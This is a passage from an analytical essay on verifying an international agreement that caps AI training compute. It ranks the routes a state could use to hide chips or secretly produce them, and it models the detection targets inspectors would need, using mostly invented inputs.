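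MIRI also argues that a state could not keep such a network secret, because technicians would have to visit each of its tens of thousands of sites. If each technician had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of reporting the project, the chance of at least one report would be 99 per cent with 1,000 technicians, but only 22 per cent with 50. The United States or China could also demand an inspection of a suspicious site, and inspectors might find evidence there that leads them to the rest of the network.

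This argument is convincing against using thousands of tiny clusters, but less so against using a few medium-sized ones. A government could staff Scher and Thiergart's twenty sites of 5,000 chips with a small number of carefully chosen people. But a site of that size breaks the rules on its own, so inspectors who found one would not need to prove that it was connected to anything.

MIRI also argues that the parties would locate a very large share of existing chips when the agreement began, leaving few for a secret network. The reply to Koopmanschap and Barten therefore depends on how well the parties carry out that first search.

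### Taking the first inventory

Scher and colleagues would begin with the largest clusters, which are the easiest to find and could be used to break the agreement soonest. Each deadline below is close to the time a cluster of that size would take to complete a banned training run. These times assume that each H100-equivalent performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second without interruption. At 40 per cent of that speed, a run would take two and a half times as long.

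| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Deadline for monitoring | Time to complete a banned run | Very useful methods for foreign inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days | Satellites, electricity monitoring, site inspections |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days | Site inspections |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days | Site inspections |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years | None specific to this size |

Scher and colleagues also consider mandatory declarations, sales records and whistleblowers very useful to foreign inspectors for clusters of every size. A few large facilities hold most of the chips, so inspectors could be monitoring the majority of chips within days, though most clusters would take much longer. On the first day, both national authorities and foreign inspectors would go to the largest data centres to stop anyone from removing chips.

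The schedule works best for chips whose owners admit to having them. The deadlines have little effect on a secret state-run project, and Scher and colleagues expect the search for such projects to continue after the second year. Koopmanschap and Barten do not examine how the United States and China would each check that the other had searched its own territory honestly.

Nuclear inspectors face a similar task when they check whether a state's first declaration is complete. Plutonium decays at a known rate, so a laboratory can estimate when it was separated, and a reactor's operating history limits how much plutonium it could have produced. Comparing this evidence with the declaration can reveal that the declaration is incomplete, as it did in North Korea in 1992, without showing where the missing material is.

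Chips offer no such physical record of a state's past activities, but the commercial records may be better. A state that makes its own plutonium also keeps the production records. Most AI chips pass through companies in several countries, so China, for example, cannot alter the delivery records of TSMC or the Korean memory makers. Inspectors would have fewer records to compare for chips that a state made at home, such as the processors SMIC produces for Huawei.

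To estimate how many chips are missing, inspectors would subtract the declared chips and those known to be destroyed from the total ever produced. They could notice that 10,000 chips were missing from 20.2 million only if the combined error in their records were below 0.05 per cent. With 200 million chips, it would have to be below 0.005 per cent. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* makes the same general point, that inspectors have to account for a larger share of the world's computing power as the total grows.

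Old chips are likely to cause the largest errors. If owners had scrapped 1 per cent of the 20.2 million without keeping proof, inspectors could not account for 202,000 chips, and a state could claim that its hidden chips were among them. The rule that a broken chip counts as working until inspectors certify its destruction would prevent this in future, but it would not account for chips that owners have already scrapped.

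Governments can reduce these errors before they reach an agreement. Scher and colleagues want national authorities to start tracking clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents before the agreement takes effect. Manufacturers could keep sales records longer, and owners could obtain certificates when they destroy chips. The agreement could require each state to account for every chip it had held since a date several years earlier. A state that began diverting chips a year in advance, as in Plan A, would have to explain the missing ones in its first declaration.

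## A worked ranking of the five routes

The three arguments support different first priorities: factories and tools, new chips, or existing chips. Ranking the routes for one imaginary state shows which assumptions account for the differences. The state has advanced fabs and has joined an agreement with a threshold of 100,000 H100-equivalents, the largest cluster limit among the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten collected.

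Nobody has measured how often inspectors would detect secret steps on the way to an AI cluster, so most of the inputs are invented.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 100,000 H100-equivalents | Aguirre's limit for a ban |
| Chips in the state | 2 million H100-equivalents | Invented |
| Capacity of its advanced fab | 240,000 wafers a year | TSMC's original plan for Arizona |
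| Working life of a chip | 5 years | Assumed, as before |
| Path coverage goals for the three time classes | 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 | Invented |
| Chance of finding the hidden data centre | 0.3 | Invented |
| Chance of detecting unreported memory and packaging | 0.3 | Invented |

A goal of 0.9 means a 90 per cent chance of detecting the path. The time classes are the IAEA's.

### How long each route would take

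**Stockpiling would take two years or less.** The state already has its chips on the day the agreement begins and only has to install them. Collecting them beforehand need not take long either. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes a range for China of 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power, which assumes only a year of preparation. Epoch AI's smuggling figures imply a world total of about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the range would be roughly 20,000 to 300,000 H100-equivalents, which includes the threshold.

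The data centres could be ordinary. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* describes projects that together would slightly exceed the threshold. The average site would have about 3,000 chips and draw 3 megawatts. The operators stated in permit documents which chips they wanted, but the managers of a secret project would presumably avoid doing so.

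**Diverting chips belongs in the class of two years or less.** The evidence from smuggling mostly supports this. Even Epoch AI's lowest estimate averages about 90,000 H100-equivalents a year over the three and a quarter years from the start of export controls to the end of 2025, enough to reach the threshold in just over 13 months. At Grunewald and Fist's median estimate for 2024, published by the think tank CNAS (2025), diversion would take about nine months. At the bottom of their range, it would take ten years and belong in the longest class. The shorter class is still the better choice because a government can take chips from its own data centres without smuggling them.

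**Misusing scanners would take two years or less.** The fab needs about 2,100 extra wafers, or 70 days of work on one scanner. Processing the wafers takes several months, and the state then has to obtain memory, package the chips and install them. The whole route might take a year.

**An undeclared fab with imported tools** would take two to five years. TSMC took three to four years to go from construction to volume production in Arizona. According to CNAS (2026), demand for AI chips has outgrown many manufacturers' forecasts, and new capacity still takes years to build. A state that has to hide the work probably can't build faster than companies with eager customers.

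However, a state could skip most of the construction by putting the imported scanners in a building that already has a cleanroom, much as SMIC could use the officially older fab at the other end of its wafer bridge. The route would then move into the shortest class.

**An undeclared fab with domestic tools** would take five years or more, with China's EUV project as a rough guide. The prototype fills nearly an entire factory floor, and engineers were still testing it months after they completed it in early 2025, according to Reuters reporting carried by OODA Loop's *How China built its 'Manhattan Project' to rival the West*. The dates given for its first working chips, 2028 and 2030, are three to five years after the prototype, and the state would still need a fab.

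The prototype is not entirely domestic, however. The news site Semafor reports that its builders used parts from older ASML machines, which a register of only complete scanners would miss. The placement also assumes that the state must develop its tools first. A state that already made reliable immersion DUV scanners, or that took scanners from its own declared fab, could finish in two to five years.

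### Setting the targets

With independent steps, the chance of detecting a path is again

*P* = 1 − ∏(1 − *p*ᵢ),

where *p*ᵢ is the chance at step *i* and ∏ multiplies the terms for all the steps. Listner and colleagues use the same product rule in their software.

All five routes end in a hidden data centre, and the three that involve new production also need memory and packaging. The rest of a route consists of its own steps, such as taking chips from a register or running extra wafers. If *G* is the goal for the path and *M* is the chance that inspectors miss all its shared steps, the target for the route's own steps is

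*q* = 1 − (1 − *G*)/*M*.

For diversion, *M* is 0.7, so *q* is 1 − 0.1/0.7, or 0.86. For misuse of a scanner, *M* is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and *q* is 0.80.

| Route | Time class | Goal (invented) | Detection from shared steps alone | Target for the route's own steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpiling | Two years or less | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.86 |
| Diverting chips | Two years or less | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.86 |
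| Misusing scanners | Two years or less | 0.9 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Undeclared fab, imported tools | Two to five years | 0.5 | 0.51 | None |
| Undeclared fab, domestic tools | Five years or more | 0.2 | 0.51 | None |

The two steps specific to scanner misuse are making the extra wafers and getting them out of the fab. Inspectors could reach a detection probability of 0.80 if they had a 55 per cent chance of detecting each step.

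Both undeclared-fab routes meet their detection goals even without a search for the fab itself. The route that uses imported tools exceeds its goal by only one percentage point, and that margin depends entirely on the checks on memory makers, packaging plants and data centres.

These shared steps differ in value. If inspectors raised their chance of finding the data centre from 0.3 to 0.5, the target would fall to 0.80 for stockpiling and diversion and to 0.71 for scanner misuse. The same improvement in detecting unreported memory and packaging would also lower the target for scanner misuse to 0.71, but it wouldn't change the targets for the two routes that use finished chips. It may still be the better use of resources, because only three companies make high-bandwidth memory, whereas a data centre could be almost anywhere. Koopmanschap and Barten similarly warn that research progress may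 be harder to achieve on finding hidden chips than on the other problems.

If the chance of finding the data centre fell to 0.1, the targets would rise to 0.89 for stockpiling and diversion and 0.84 for scanner misuse. The fab with imported tools would need 0.21 at its own steps, and the one with domestic tools would still need nothing. The changes are small because the example relies little on finding the data centre.

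A whistleblower programme could make up for the loss. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* argues that whistleblowers and chain-of-custody checks could remain effective even if a state split its computing among fairly small clusters. Every route needs people, so the programme would act as another step that all the routes share. If it had a 20 per cent chance of success (an invented figure) and data-centre detection returned to 0.3, the targets would fall to 0.82 for stockpiling and diversion and 0.74 for scanner misuse.

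### The same target can mean very different work

Stockpiling and diversion have the same target, but inspectors would find it much easier to meet for diversion.

If the state diverted 100,000 chips from a register of 2 million, 5 per cent of the entries would be false. Suppose another 1 per cent of the chips (invented) were missing for innocent reasons, such as careless disposal. Inspectors could pick 80 entries at random, verify the identity of each chip, and raise an alarm if three or more were missing. They would detect the diversion about 87 per cent of the time. If the state were honest, they would raise a false alarm about 5 per cent of the time. They could repeat the check every few months at little cost if they had access to every site on the register.

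For a stockpile, inspectors have to compare the state's first declaration with an independent estimate of what it owns. A gap of 100,000 chips is suspicious only if ordinary errors rarely produce one so large. If the errors follow a bell curve and inspectors again accept false alarms 5 per cent of the time, a detection probability of 0.86 requires the standard deviation of the error to be below about 37,000 chips, or 1.8 per cent of the stock. Outside researchers cannot yet trace 22 per cent of the world's frontier chips to an owner. Investigators with access to company accounts would do much better, but 1.8 per cent would be hard to achieve for a stock that owners have bought, resold and scrapped for years.

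Scanner misuse falls somewhere between the two. Inspectors know which fabs to visit, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates fab inspections, including inventory audits, as highly feasible within a year. But inspectors would depend on exposure counters and yield data that the fab might not want to share.

For this state and this threshold, stockpiling ranks first because it has the highest target and requires the hardest work from inspectors. Scanner misuse ranks second. Diversion ranks third because inspectors can meet its target with little effort. The fab with imported tools is fourth, and the fab with domestic tools is last.

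### When failures go together

The targets change if a state that hides one step well also hides the others well. In the extreme case described earlier, inspectors' chance of detecting a path equals their chance of detecting the step that is easiest to detect.

| Route | Target if steps are independent | Target if data-centre detection is 0.1 | Target if failures fully coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
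| Stockpiling; diverting chips | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Misusing scanners | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Undeclared fab, imported tools | None | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Undeclared fab, domestic tools | None | None | None |

The last column uses the original 0.3 for both shared steps. Correlation barely affects stockpiling and diversion, because each depends on a strong check at a single step. It matters most for the fab with imported tools, which met its goal only by combining two weak checks. An inspectorate that planned from the independent figures would not look for the fab, and would have a 30 per cent chance of detecting the route, not the 51 per cent it expected.

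A leak could cause every check to fail at once. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance (an invented figure) that the state has bought the inspection schedule and can hide everything in time. To keep the overall chance of detection at 0.9, inspectors would need detection probabilities of 0.92 for stockpiling and diversion and 0.89 for scanner misuse when there was no leak. If the chance of a leak were 10 per cent, they would have to be certain of detecting the path whenever there was no leak. Above 10 per cent, no set of targets could achieve 0.9 overall, and spending on the inspectorate's own security would be worth more than spending on additional checks.

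### Lowering the threshold

The threshold matters most to the argument that existing chips should come first. The table repeats the calculations for stockpiling and diversion at lower thresholds, using invented figures for data-centre detection.

| Threshold in H100-equivalents | Chance of finding the data centre (invented) | Target for the route's own step | Random checks needed for diversion | Largest standard deviation allowed in the first inventory |
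|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.3 | 0.86 | 80 | 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.89 | About 3,900 | 0.17% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.90 | About 350,000 | 0.017% |

At 10,000 chips, inspectors would need a far more accurate inventory than current records allow, but 3,900 random checks would still be manageable. This supports Koopmanschap and Barten, who expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. At 1,000 chips, random checks become impractical too, because the few diverted chips are mixed in with the 20,000 missing for innocent reasons.

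Koopmanschap and Barten think chip tracking depends little on the threshold, since inspectors follow each chip individually. That holds if every chip reports regularly, or if owners can account for every loss. If no chips were lost innocently, the three rows would need only 38, 439 and about 4,600 checks. The rule that Scher and colleagues propose for certifying destroyed chips could therefore save a lot of work when the threshold is low.

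Lower thresholds also shorten the quick routes. The fab could make 10,000 H100-equivalents by using one scanner for a week. Building a secret fab would still take years, although a smaller one would be easier to hide. If goals depended only on time, a lower threshold would shift effort further towards existing and newly made chips and away from the search for secret fabs.

### Early years and later years

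Stockpiling is most urgent on the first day. Suppose the state has hidden 200,000 H100-equivalents of evenly spread ages. If each chip lasts five years, half will have worn out after two and a half years, leaving the state at the threshold of 100,000, and the rest will have worn out after five. An inspectorate that kept the same threshold could then drop the route from its ranking.

The threshold probably could not stay the same, because better training methods would make the remaining chips more useful. If the parties lowered it to account for this, the old stockpile would remain a violation almost until the last chip failed.

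Diversion and scanner misuse remain possible throughout, so they rise in the ranking as stockpiling declines. A secret fab begins to matter when it produces chips, perhaps in the fourth or fifth year. Inspectors need to look for it earlier, because the state imports the tools and constructs the building in the first few years, and those steps may be the easiest to notice.

A long route also gives inspectors more chances to detect it. If they had an independent 16 per cent chance each year of noticing a fab under construction, they would have a 50 per cent chance over four years, which would meet the goal of 0.5 without counting the chance of detection at the shared steps. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers it very difficult to build a chip supply chain in secret and suggests that international rules and whistleblower programmes may be enough to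 detect one. If so, 16 per cent a year is a modest requirement.

The register of scanners should therefore start early, even though secret fabs rank low, because the chance to catch a scanner being imported is gone once it is in a hidden building.

### First quantity or total output

The IAEA ranks paths by how long a state would need to obtain one significant quantity. By the same measure, diverting chips ranks well ahead of building a secret fab. The order can reverse if inspectors count all the chips that a route eventually supplies.

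Suppose that reasonably good checks limit diversion to 20,000 chips a year, while a secret fab makes 100,000 a year starting at the end of the fourth year. Suppose also that each chip works for five years. The fab catches up at the end of the fifth year, when each route has supplied 100,000 chips. The table also includes a faster diversion rate of 60,000 chips a year. All three rates are invented.

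| Working chips at the end of | Diverting 20,000 a year | Diverting 60,000 a year | Secret fab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2 | 40,000 | 120,000 | 0 |
| Year 4 | 80,000 | 240,000 | 0 |
| Year 5 | 100,000 | 300,000 | 100,000 |
| Year 7 | 100,000 | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| Year 9 | 100,000 | 300,000 | 500,000 |

The slower diversion takes five years to reach the threshold, so it falls outside the class of two years or less. To stay in that class, diversion has to supply at least 50,000 chips a year. The fab in the example also needs exactly five years, which puts it on the border between the two longer classes. If it opened a few months late, its goal would drop from 0.5 to 0.2, even though it would eventually supply just as many chips a year.

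Kim and colleagues warn about errors in time estimates, which could have serious consequences here. Suppose such an error led analysts to give the fab a goal of 20 per cent, and the chance of finding the data centre was 10 per cent. The shared steps would detect the route 37 per cent of the time, so the analysts would conclude that they had effort to spare when they were 13 points short of the correct goal of 50 per cent.

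Output also affects deterrence. Under the condition derived earlier, a 50 per cent chance of detection deters a state only if the harm from being caught is at least as great as the benefit of success, and a 20 per cent chance only if the harm is at least four times the benefit. A fab that can sustain 500,000 working chips offers a greater benefit than a diversion that levels off at 100,000, so deterring it takes a higher chance of detection or a heavier penalty. This is the strongest reason to accept the priority that Scher and colleagues give to tools.

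An inspectorate could account for the fab's output by raising its detection goal to 0.9. The target for the fab's own steps would then be 0.80, the same as for scanner misuse. Meeting it would require about a 33 per cent chance of detection in each of the four years of construction. The fab would then rank with the short routes, but it would not displace stockpiling, because the inventory is still the harder task and has to come first.

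### Are two-year classes too wide?

The class of two years or less includes both a stockpile that the state could switch on within weeks and a diversion that takes 20 months. The difference matters because a cluster of this size could break some agreements very quickly. Koopmanschap and Barten list proposals that set different limits on the total number of operations in a training run. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, 100,000 H100s would reach these limits in the following times.

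| Proposal | Banned training run | Time for 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10<sup>24</sup> operations | 7 hours |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10<sup>25</sup> operations | 3 days |
| Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 10<sup>27</sup> operations | About 290 days |

Under the two strictest limits, inspectors have to detect the path before the cluster starts, because finding the data centre even a week later would be too late. Under the loosest limit, they would have most of a year to find it while it was running. The detection figures for the data centre should therefore depend on which limit the agreement sets, and 0.3 may be too high for the two strictest.

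The nuclear classes also assume that the amount of material a weapon needs stays roughly the same while the state works towards it. At the threefold yearly improvement assumed earlier, a training run that needed 100,000 H100-equivalents would need only 410 after five years, which could be made from nine wafers. A secret fab that took five years to build could therefore be tiny and still let the state do what the threshold was meant to prevent. Improvement might slow considerably if the agreement also restricted research into training methods, but the parties could not assume that it would.

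Splitting the shortest class at six months would help. If the goal for routes under six months were 0.95 (an invented figure), the target for stockpiling would rise to 0.93, while diversion and scanner misuse would keep their targets. Stockpiling would then rank first on the numbers alone.

With narrower classes, analysts' errors would move more routes across a boundary. Such estimates are still uncertain, as the wide range for smuggling shows. A reasonable compromise would be to use the six-month class only for routes whose chips already exist, where the main uncertainty is how long installation takes. For the longer routes, the parties could keep broad classes and review them every year, because hardware and training methods change much faster than nuclear technology.

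### A state without advanced fabs

Now suppose the state has no advanced fabs and only 200,000 declared H100-equivalents (an invented figure). The goals and the chances of detecting the shared steps stay the same.

| Route | State with advanced fabs | State without advanced fabs |
|---|---|---|
| Stockpiling | Two years or less; target 0.86 | Two years or less; target 0.86 |
| Diverting chips | Two years or less; target 0.86 | Two years or less; target 0.86 |
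| Misusing scanners | Two years or less; target 0.80 | Not available |
| Undeclared fab, imported tools | Two to five years; no target | Five years or more; no target |
| Undeclared fab, domestic tools | Five years or more; no target | Five years or more; no target |

The fab with imported tools moves into the longest class because the state, with no engineers who have run such a process, would need longer to get working chips from its trial wafers. The detection goal for this route falls to 0.2, which checks on the shared steps meet even if data-centre detection drops to 0.1 or if failures fully coincide. Almost all the effort therefore goes to finished chips. Checks on memory and packaging add nothing on the two short routes, so inspectors have to rely on the inventory, the register and the search for data centres.

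The state could hardly reach the threshold by diverting its own chips, because it would have to take half of those on its register, and inspectors making three random checks would have about an 88 per cent chance of noticing. It would do better to import chips diverted abroad. Listner and colleagues note that in the nuclear case, the evidence for undeclared import could be anywhere in the world. For chips, much of it would be in the exporting countries' registers. Inspectors would need about 3,500 random checks to detect, with the same confidence, a loss of 100,000 from all 20.2 million frontier chips, which is only 0.5 per cent. They would also have to make those checks outside the state whose routes they were ranking.
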